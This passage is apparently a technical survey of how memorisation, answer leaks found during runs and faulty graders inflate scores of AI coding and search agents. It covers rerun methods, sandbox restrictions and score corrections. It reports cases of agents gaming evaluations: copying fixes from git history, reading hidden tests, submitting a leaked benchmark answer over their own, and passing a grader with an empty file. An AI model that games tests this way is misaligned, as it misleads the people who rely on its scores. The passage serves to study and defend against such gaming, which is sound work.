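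A better method is to remove what the model might remember without changing the difficulty of the task. Chen and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified by renaming files, classes and functions throughout each project, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the code, rewrote the parts near the fault and reworded the issue. Together, these changes lowered the pass rates of four models by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Agents also needed far more steps, and in the two models whose steps they analysed, over 80% of the extra steps were for exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

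But `LedgerSuite` reveals less about database queries than `QuerySet` does, so the renamed code would be harder to navigate even for someone who had never seen Django. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model's pass rate was 17.27%, or only 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified it had lost about a quarter of its passes. A similar loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions is more informative, because it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified and by only 8% on the new tasks. Familiarity therefore probably explains a good part of the effect.

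For web search, *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) provides the best comparison. It begins with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long searches. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Agents with search tools finished many questions in very few steps, apparently because they already had a likely answer and only had to confirm it.

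Fan and colleagues then built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The cluster of very short searches also largely disappeared.

Skill alone is unlikely to explain the short searches on BrowseComp. A good researcher can keep a search short by picking the right query first, but that skill should also shorten searches on new questions of equal difficulty. The new questions in LiveBrowseComp don't seem to be harder, since people using only web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar times.

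The models had not necessarily memorised BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues point out that a model with broad knowledge can guess the answer to a question it has never seen. Either way, the score is misleading as a measure of the ability to search, though this matters less to someone who just wants correct answers.

### Remedies and what they cost

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's authors put in its files so that AI developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. Adding one takes almost no effort. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that benchmark authors protect published test data with passwords. But developers can only use a canary string to find copies that contain it. For example, the fixes for many *SWE-bench* tasks are part of Django's code, which has no canary string.

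Authors can also write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI did this for GDPval, where professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, and it calls the approach "resource-intensive". *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes a related approach, with experts writing programming tasks set in unfamiliar code. However, outsiders can't check secret tasks for faults. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. That July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that pass rates on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also retracted the recommendation, because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI could not have audited the tasks if they had all been secret. Private tasks also become less private when anyone tests a model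 on a company's servers, because this sends the tasks to that company.

Tasks dated after a model's training cut-off avoid the problem of copies, but models that train on later data may well know the answers, so somebody has to keep producing new tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, two collections of recent bug repairs, still add tasks, while the last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro covers July to September 2025. For bug repairs, software can do much of the work. Jiang and colleagues describe automatic pipelines that collect tasks and set up their environments. LiveBrowseComp needed people to test its questions. Three tried each one, and it was dropped if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Others checked that older web pages could not supply the recent facts.

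The evaluator also has to know the model's training cut-off, and Yang, Qin and colleagues found no documented one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model that learned about Django in training will still be familiar with the project when the bug is new. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a new task can still have weak tests.

Rewriting old tasks saves the effort of finding new ones, but light rewriting does little to prevent contamination. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) cites earlier work which found that paraphrasing and translation do not prevent it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, rewording only the issue lowered pass rates by at most two points. The full disguise had a larger effect, but GPT-5.4-mini processed about 3.5 times as much text per task, which makes every run more expensive. People also had to check samples of the rewritten tasks to confirm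 they were still the same.

### Comparing scores after the tasks have changed

New tasks make progress harder to measure. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the newer tasks, but the newer tasks may also be harder, so the whole difference can't be attributed to memorization.

If both agents are still available, the evaluator can run both on the new tasks. Otherwise, the evaluator can use a method from educational testing that links two versions of a test, called *forms*, through tasks that appear in both, called *anchor items*. Suppose a team tested an old agent on form A and a new one on form B. Each form has 200 tasks, including the same 50 anchor items.

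| Tasks | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors, in both forms | 30 (60%) | 36 (72%) |
| 150 tasks only in form A | 90 (60%) | not tested |
| 150 tasks only in form B | not tested | 96 (64%) |
| Whole form | 120 (60%) | 132 (66%) |

The new agent's total is only six points higher, but it beat the old one by 12 points on the anchors. It did worse on the tasks only in form B than on the anchors, so those tasks are apparently harder. *Item response theory* turns this into a calculation. In its simplest version, the probability that agent $j$ solves task $i$ is

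$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the agent's ability and $b_i$ the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the agent has a 50% chance. If all the anchors have a difficulty of 0, the old agent's ability is 0.41 and the new agent's is 0.94. The new agent's 64% then puts the difficulty of the new tasks at 0.37. From this the formula predicts that the old agent would have solved about 51% of the new tasks and 53% of form B as a whole. On form B, the new agent is therefore about 13 points better.

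The anchors are essential because the formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. If the two forms shared no tasks and no agents, it would be impossible to tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or an easier form.

The method requires anchors that resemble the rest of the test, and the scaffold, budget and grader must stay the same. A task that is hard for one agent must also be hard for the others, which is doubtful when only some of the models have practised in similar environments. The method also needs enough anchors. With 50, the 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −6 to +30, assuming the two sets of results are independent. Evaluators may also have only a few dozen models from which to estimate difficulty, many of them closely related, whereas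 examination boards can use results from thousands of pupils.

Leaked anchors are a worse problem, and anchors are especially likely to leak because they are the oldest tasks in the test. Suppose the new agent is no better than the old one but has memorized the fixes to six anchors that it could not otherwise have repaired. It would still solve 36 anchors. The calculation would count those six passes as ability, making the new tasks look hard when they are in fact slightly easier than the old ones. Both explanations fit the table exactly. If only a few anchors have leaked, an evaluator may notice that these have suddenly become easier than the rest for newer models. If most have leaked, there are too few unaffected anchors to make the change noticeable.

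The evaluator can instead link the forms by running an old agent on the new form. A model whose training ended before anyone wrote the new tasks can't have memorised them. Murphy mentions the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to compare models tested on different tasks. Such comparisons need a chain of overlapping results, which breaks when a company withdraws an old model before anyone has run it on the new tasks. Evaluators also drop models. Murphy removed some from a tournament between agents because they performed poorly, cost too much or had unreliable providers.

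Models whose weights are public are safer for this purpose, since a team can store a copy along with the scaffold and run it on every new form. But an old model may solve so few of the new tasks that its score gives little information about their difficulty. The team therefore has to add stronger reference models while the old ones can still solve a fair share of the tasks.

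## Keeping the answers out of reach during the run

Looking up answers during a test can inflate an agent's score even if its training data contained none of the tasks. A model cannot have memorised the fix for a bug that users reported after its training ended, but the project usually publishes the fix soon afterwards, and an agent tested a few months later may look it up.

### Where agents find the answers

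The web is the most obvious place for an agent to find answers during a run. Researchers publish benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and other people upload copies. Exam questions appear on flashcard sites and forums, and papers about a benchmark print some of its questions as examples. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may therefore find the question with the answer next to it.

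In bug-repair tasks, the agent gets an old version of a project that is still being developed in public, and the newer versions contain the fix. Shao and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task about Open Library, an online book catalogue. The agent downloaded the public project, searched its history for the fix and copied the files. The task's ID contained the identifier of the change that fixed the bug.

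Sometimes the environment already contains the answer. Git, a tool programmers use, stores every past state of a project. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found in an audit that the environments for SWE-bench Pro included the full git history, with the fix in it. Shao and colleagues found that an agent working on a task about the Ansible automation software could read both the repaired code and the hidden tests. The agent ran the tests and checked that its files matched the repaired ones exactly. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) summarises experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which some models went to the change that held the solution after barely exploring the code.

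Agents don't always use such a leak. In AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, one task is to write a fast program that joins two tables. The expected results were in a folder the agent could read, but it wrote a real program and never opened them. Finding answers that an agent could read therefore shows only that its score could be inflated.

Information can also carry over from earlier work. Shao and colleagues describe a task that required the agent to write one robust program for Core War, a game where small programs fight each other. The test kept part of the program's memory between rounds against the same opponent. The agent's program tried two strategies in the early rounds, recorded which won more often and then used that one.

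That happened within a single task, but it could also happen between tasks if the scaffold saves notes or the evaluator reuses an environment. *SWE-bench* would be especially vulnerable because it takes many tasks from the same project at different dates. The starting code for a SymPy task from 2022 already contains the fixes for SymPy tasks from 2019. An agent that did the 2022 task first could have the answer to a 2019 task in its notes.

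Starting every run with a fresh environment and an empty memory prevents this. It would be the wrong choice for a product meant to learn from previous jobs, because the memory is part of what the evaluator wants to test. The evaluator can instead keep the memory and set the tasks in date order, so that the starting code never contains the answer to a later task.

### Two studies of search-time contamination

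When an agent finds test material through a search, researchers call it *search-time contamination*. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions from experts, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Han and colleagues checked the web addresses that the agents retrieved and found copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, saw that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer.

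Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. On GPQA, the block lowered the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on questions where the agents had found a copy, even though the agents had originally done no better on these questions than on the others. These questions were probably harder than average, which hid the benefit of finding a copy.

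The 3% figure may not hold for other agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The figure also leaves out copies on all other sites. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell. Some of the newer pages may have been copies of the test, but others may just have been useful. The filter can also miss pages that lack a date.

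Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three grades of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites with exam questions.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent retrieves the question together with its answer.

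The open agent Tongyi Deep Research was tested on six medical benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA, Medbullets, the medical parts of MMLU, and 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. It found explicit answers to 24% of the MedMCQA questions and to between 1% and 8% of the questions in each of the other five. Suspicious web addresses were much more common than explicit answers, but they did not reliably raise the agent's scores. It scored higher on the questions with such addresses in four benchmarks and lower in the other two.

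Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from the HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 without a suspicious address. However, the agent found an explicit answer to only three questions. If it had missed all three without those answers, its score would have dropped by two points. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the rest of the gap between the two scores.

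The same subtraction makes contamination appear to have lowered the agent's score on MedMCQA, which was 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the questions without a suspicious address. A likely reason is that agents search longer on hard questions and so come across more leaks. Comparing different groups of questions is therefore a poor way to measure inflation.

Leaks can also be common without raising scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99% right with search and 97% without it.

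### Running the task again without the leak

A better method is the *paired rerun*, in which the same agent does the same task with the leak and without it. Shao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. If scores run from 0 to 1, a gap of 1 means the agent got full marks with the shortcut and would have got nothing without it.

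Shao and colleagues report this gap for five cases, with values from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest comes from a task to summarise a book chapter, where the grader gave full marks to an empty file. These five are the cases with a usable comparison, so the range can't be used to estimate how large the gap usually is.

The 0.447 figure is for Frontier Science, the set of problems whose solutions appear in published papers. Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison with runs on the same tasks that did not use the source. But it also exactly equals the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the remaining runs (0.403). If hard problems were more common among the remaining runs, part of the gap reflects their difficulty, so 0.447 is probably safest to treat as a rough estimate.

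A fair comparison of runs with and without the leak keeps the model, scaffold, budget and grader the same and removes only the leak. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models answered 26.1% of a set of search questions correctly without any tools, counting a question as correct if at least one of four attempts succeeded. When the models could search a collection that had every document supporting the answers removed, the figure dropped to 6.2%. The fruitless searches apparently led them away from answers they already knew. A rerun that removes legitimate evidence along with the leak can therefore greatly overstate the leak's effect.

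If the agent finds the same answer somewhere else, the gap comes out too small. The AI company Poolside describes running into this problem in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. After the company cleaned up the history in its test environments, agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the projects and their fixes.

Chance can also create a gap where there is no leak. Suppose an agent with a 60% chance of passing each task passes 120 of 200, and the evaluator reruns only those 120. About 48 will fail, so the pass rate on those tasks will drop from 1.0 to about 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing tasks without looking at whether they passed, or by rerunning the tasks both with and without the leak.

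Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a small rerun of this kind. An improved detection system flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the agents got eight of them right. The total score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9% and given the agents no credit for the eight questions they could answer without the leaks. Anthropic did not also rerun the questions with the leaks in place, so some of the three failures may be due to chance.

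### From the gap to the whole score

Reports of half a point of inflation and reports of a gap of 0.8 can both be right, because they measure different things. The inflation of the whole score is the share of tasks affected, multiplied by the average gap on those tasks:

$$\text{inflation} = p \times G$$

If a leak affects 5% of the tasks and the gap on them is 0.8, it adds 4 points to the score.

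The software company Cursor found much more inflation in SWE-bench Pro. According to gmagazine, 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max in Cursor's study had retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the project history and closed off most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The runs that had retrieved the fix covered about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), so the average gap on those tasks was about 0.26.

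| Test | Tasks affected | Gap on those tasks | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, Perplexity's agents (Han and colleagues) | 3.4% | about 0.15 | about 0.5 points |
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max (Cursor) | about 55% | about 0.26 | 14.1 points |

The inflation differs by a factor of almost 60 between the last two rows, although the gap is nearly the same, because the agents found answers at different rates. In both cases, the agents would apparently have passed about three quarters of the affected tasks anyway. Cursor's restrictions also blocked legitimate sources, so the true gap there may be smaller.

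Inflated scores distort comparisons most when the inflation differs between agents. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points in the stricter test, 6.6 more than Opus. A difference that large could easily reverse the ranking of two agents whose ordinary scores are a few points apart.

### Closing the routes

Evaluators can restrict what an agent reads in several ways, but each method leaves some leaks and removes something that people use in ordinary work.

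| Defence | Leaks that remain | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain sites | Copies on other sites | Useful material on the blocked sites |
| Allow only certain sites | Answers on the allowed sites | Most documentation, forums and web searches |
| No network | Files and history in the environment | All online research |
| Frozen document collection | Answers in the collection | Changing pages and the size of the web |

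Blocking sites is easy and leaves most of the web available, but the evaluator has to know where the copies are. HLE and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found open copies that other users had uploaded. Some of those users had removed the canary strings. For HLE, Anthropic blocks a list of sites and reviews the transcripts. A model flags suspicious runs, staff check them, and confirmed cases count as wrong. An improved version of this review later found three more cases.

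Cursor's test allows access only to package registries, the sites from which programmers install software libraries. This is much stricter, but a registry may also offer later releases of the project the agent is repairing, so the evaluator has to hide those too. A short list of reputable sources can also leak answers. The agent Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark based on PubMed abstracts. They report leaks for most of these questions, but give the number as 78 in one place and 65 in another.

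Cutting off the network does not remove answers that are already inside the environment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* points out that an agent with a command line can search a project's history for the fix unless the evaluator takes precautions. Cursor removes the history before the run and restores it for grading. Programmers often use the history to find out when a bug appeared and why somebody wrote a piece of code, so removing it makes the task less realistic and possibly harder. The company Superconductor deletes only the history after the starting point and blocks access to GitHub.

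None of this works for a test of web search, where the agent needs something to search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) replaces the live web with a frozen collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's o3 model was given the answers and looked for web pages that supported them. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking these pages and adding missing ones. The collection averages 6.1 supporting documents per question, along with about 76 that look relevant but don't help.

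Because every agent searches the same documents, evaluators can change one component at a time. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a traditional keyword search, and 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with keyword search, 35.4% with the newer method, and 93.5% when given all the supporting documents. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the documents, a conclusion that would be hard to establish on the live web.

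The collection is much smaller than the web, and Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding millions of other pages. They describe the enlarged collection as ten times the original size, but at 9.77 million documents it is almost 100 times as large. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the newer search method and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. They conclude that the collection's size does not change which agents and search methods do best. But they tested only two agents this way, both weak, so a stronger agent may well be affected differently.

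The choice of questions is another limitation. Chen and colleagues dropped questions when o3 returned no usable evidence, when they could not download a page, or when the students could not complete the evidence. The 830 questions that remain may be easier to research than the ones they dropped.

Newer collections are larger. *CORE* (2026) describes one that pairs 232 questions with 6.08 million Wikipedia pages, and another that uses a web collection of 400 billion tokens that others gathered for a different purpose. The second keeps only questions for which the web collection supports every step of the reasoning. Freezing the documents does not remove what a model remembers from training, so evaluators should also run the questions without tools.

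### When looking it up is part of the job

Blocking a source makes sense only if using it would undermine the claim. As with knowledge from training, this depends on whether the claim is about open-source projects or private code. A programmer who gets a bug report about SymPy would sensibly check whether a newer version has already fixed the problem, so a test that forbids this underestimates how well an agent handles such reports. If the claim is about a company's private code, the same search leaks the answer, because a programmer working on that code would have no published fix to find.

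One way to judge whether a source is a leak is to ask whether it would also be available in the work that the claim is about. A doctor can look up a study on PubMed but will not find a patient's case on a flashcard site with the right diagnosis underneath. The PubMed abstract behind a PubMedQA question is therefore legitimate evidence for a claim about answering medical questions with the help of the literature, even though Wang and colleagues count it as contamination. It is a leak if the claim is about reasoning from medical knowledge alone.

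Some pages are off limits even in a test of web search. An agent completes a BrowseComp task as intended if it finds the missing fact in an old newspaper article, but not if it finds a list of BrowseComp answers.

Choosing different tasks can remove the conflict. Cursor prefers tasks from private code for this reason. These have no published fix to find, so agents can use the web and the other tools they would have in real work. When only public tasks are available, the evaluator can run them with and without web access and report the two scores separately. The score with web access is closer to what a user would get on similar public projects, and the score without it is better evidence of what the agent can work out for itself.

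## Building a grader that accepts only real success

Even when an agent has no access to the answers, a faulty grader can give it the wrong score by rejecting correct work or accepting failed work. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct work that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of failed work that it rejects. A grader with perfect outcome validity would have a value of 1 for both.

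Evaluators need both numbers, because overall accuracy can make a useless grader look good. If an agent repairs 20 of 200 bugs, a grader that rejects every patch is right 90% of the time.

### How each kind of grader errs

| Grader | Rejects correct work when | Accepts failed work when |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run on the agent's code | They require a detail that the task never stated | They miss part of the required behaviour |
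| Check of the final state | The agent reached a valid state that the evaluator did not foresee | It covers too little of the environment |
| Text matching | The right answer has a different wording or format | The right string appears among wrong or irrelevant ones |
| LLM judge | The answer is right but unlike the reference | The answer is empty, persuasive or written to influence the judge |
| Expert review | The expert does not recognise an unusual solution | The expert has no time to check everything |

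Text matching is easy to run but crude. Zhu and colleagues, who wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found grading faults in WebArena, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks on websites. For some tasks, the grader only checked whether the reply contained the right string, so a reply could pass even if it also contained irrelevant text. For tasks with no valid answer, an LLM judge accepted an empty reply. These faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues also cite a grader that lowered scores by 5.3% because it made unstated assumptions about the format of answers.

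Tests that run the agent's code can accept incorrect programs if the inputs are poorly chosen. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics chips, and the grader compares each program's output with that of a reference program on random data. The grader varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points. Using many random inputs doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a program that always returns zero passes any test that uses only negative inputs.

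A grader that checks the final state must accept every acceptable result. If two flights fit a customer's request, it must accept a booking on either. It must also check for changes that should not have happened, because an agent that books the right flight but cancels another customer's booking has failed the task.

A grader sometimes checks for a sign of success that can also appear when the agent has failed. CVE-Bench includes an attack that makes a web application's database pause, so that the attacker can infer the database's contents from the delay. The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but the log could include commands that had never run. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes a fix that requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 points, which the checklist's paper reports as 33.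 Because the change affected only nine tasks, the figure probably refers to those tasks rather than the whole benchmark. In two other tasks, the old grader had counted a failed login as a success.

LLM judges can grade answers that no rule could anticipate, and on narrow questions they can be quite accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on judging whether two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.87) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.97). Deciding whether an agent has completed a long task is much harder, so these figures don't indicate how accurate a judge would be at that. Zhu and colleagues recommend a pilot experiment to check how accurate the judge is and whether it gives the same verdict twice.

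Evaluators usually check all these graders against expert review. It is slow and expensive, though, and experts miss faults too.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified before its release. For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks that passed this screening, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers confirmed serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

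In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too *narrow* because they enforced details of one solution. One such task concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the types declared for variables. The developers' fix added a function, `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention. The tests import this function by name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests can check anything.

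In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too *wide*, checking behavior that the description had not asked for. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three issues with one function in a single pull request. The benchmark's description covers only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

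OpenAI selected these tasks for their difficulty, and unfair tests make a task look difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. The selection also made the audit likely to find strict tests and miss lenient ones, because a task that accepts bad patches has a high pass rate and would rarely have been among the 138.

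*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. Two LLM judges were given the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both judges answered no for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks whose fairness was known from earlier audits and results, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. Those were mostly clear-cut cases, so the judges probably do worse on borderline tasks.

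Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to add between 33 and 60 tasks to the score of each of the top 30 submissions. But the looser tests also accept incorrect patches. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed, so some of the 61% are probably wrong.

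Other researchers have looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote tests for code that the original tests had not reached. They also created plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. However, added tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because these tests were tied to the developers' particular fix.

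The two errors partly cancel out. Loosening the strict tests would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 points, and strengthening the weak ones lowered the leader's score by almost 17. A total score can therefore be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong, but it is of little help to a programmer who wants to know which kinds of bug the agent can repair.

### What later audits found in SWE-bench Pro

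SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones, even though the agent gets a written list of requirements with each problem, which should make the tests fairer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reported an audit of 100 random tasks in which the most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task, people should be able to register for a website without an email address, but the tests always supply one, so a solution that still requires it can pass. Another task's tests predate a correction by the project's developers, so they fail an agent that correctly implements "is not one of". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two.

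Datacurve's May 2026 audit also checked the grader's verdicts. The company drew 30 tasks at random, let ten agent configurations attempt each one three times, and had an LLM judge decide whether the patches worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's grader accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and about a third of its verdicts were wrong.

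The 24% of wrong rejections and 8.5% of wrong acceptances are probably shares of all runs, since they add up to 32.5%. If the grader had instead rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, its overall error rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%, not near a third. If 60% of the runs had passed, specificity would be about 0.65 on the first reading and 0.92 on the second. Datacurve also has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports much lower error rates. An LLM judge can also make mistakes.

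OpenAI's July audit, which led it to withdraw its recommendation, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a group of software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and confirmed 249 (34.1%). The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Neither total includes any broken tasks that the filter missed. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the tasks for overly strict tests alone.

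*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the old benchmark's 731 tasks, or 66%. That figure is not the share of tasks on which the old benchmark gave wrong verdicts, because in 223 cases the only change specific to the task was to its grading files, for example to stop the grader from running unrelated tests, and another 15 edits fixed no defect. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was that the tests required something the instructions did not state, which affected 141 tasks.

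The repairs took 23 engineers 404 hours. If the tests required some unstated behaviour, the engineers added it to the instructions. If the tests depended on how the developers had happened to write their fix, the engineers discarded the task, since stating the requirement would have given the solution away. For each task whose instructions had been revised, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then wrote a solution. The revision was kept only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This *blind re-implementation* directly checks sensitivity, though one accepted solution does not prove that the grader accepts every correct one.

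On the 642 tasks in the new version, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct the total score without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The observed pass rate $p$ consists of correct work that the grader accepts and failed work that it wrongly accepts:

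$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. The estimator works for any grader that returns pass or fail.

Take the agent that passed 120 of 200 bug-repair tasks, and suppose the tests have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. Rounded to whole tasks, the verdicts would look like this:

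| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repaired | 103 | 11 | 114 |
| Bug not repaired | 17 | 69 | 86 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The score is only three points too high because most of the errors cancel out. If the specificity is 0.6, the same 120 passes give a true rate of 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. In that case, the agent repaired only 80 bugs. The tests accepted 72 of these repairs and 48 patches that don't work.

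In practice, the team has to estimate the error rates from runs that people have reviewed. Suppose reviewers find 50 correct and 50 wrong patches, and the tests accept 45 of the correct ones and reject 40 of the wrong ones. The estimated sensitivity and specificity are again 0.9 and 0.8, but the 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. From this uncertainty alone, the corrected score could be anywhere from 47% to 62%.

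*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the correction divides by 0.1, so a one-point change in the pass rate moves the corrected score by ten points. When they add up to exactly 1, the grader accepts good and bad work equally often, and the pass rate contains no information about the true rate.

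### When the error rates depend on the agent

A team that measures a grader's error rates on one agent's runs and applies them to another agent assumes that the grader errs equally often on both. Suppose agents A and B both score 60%. The team finds a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on A's work and reports a corrected success rate of 57% for both. If the grader's sensitivity on B's work is also 0.9 but its specificity is only 0.6, B's true success rate is 40%, 17 points below A's.

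Specificity can fall as agents improve, even if none of them tries to cheat, because a larger share of their remaining mistakes can be hard to detect. Suppose the tests reject every patch that crashes and half of those that are wrong in a subtle way. A weak agent produces 100 bad patches, of which 80 crash and 20 are subtly wrong. The tests reject 90 of them, so the specificity is 0.9. A stronger agent produces only 40 bad patches, but 30 are subtly wrong. The same tests reject the 10 that crash and 15 of the others, which is 25 of 40, or a specificity of about 0.63.

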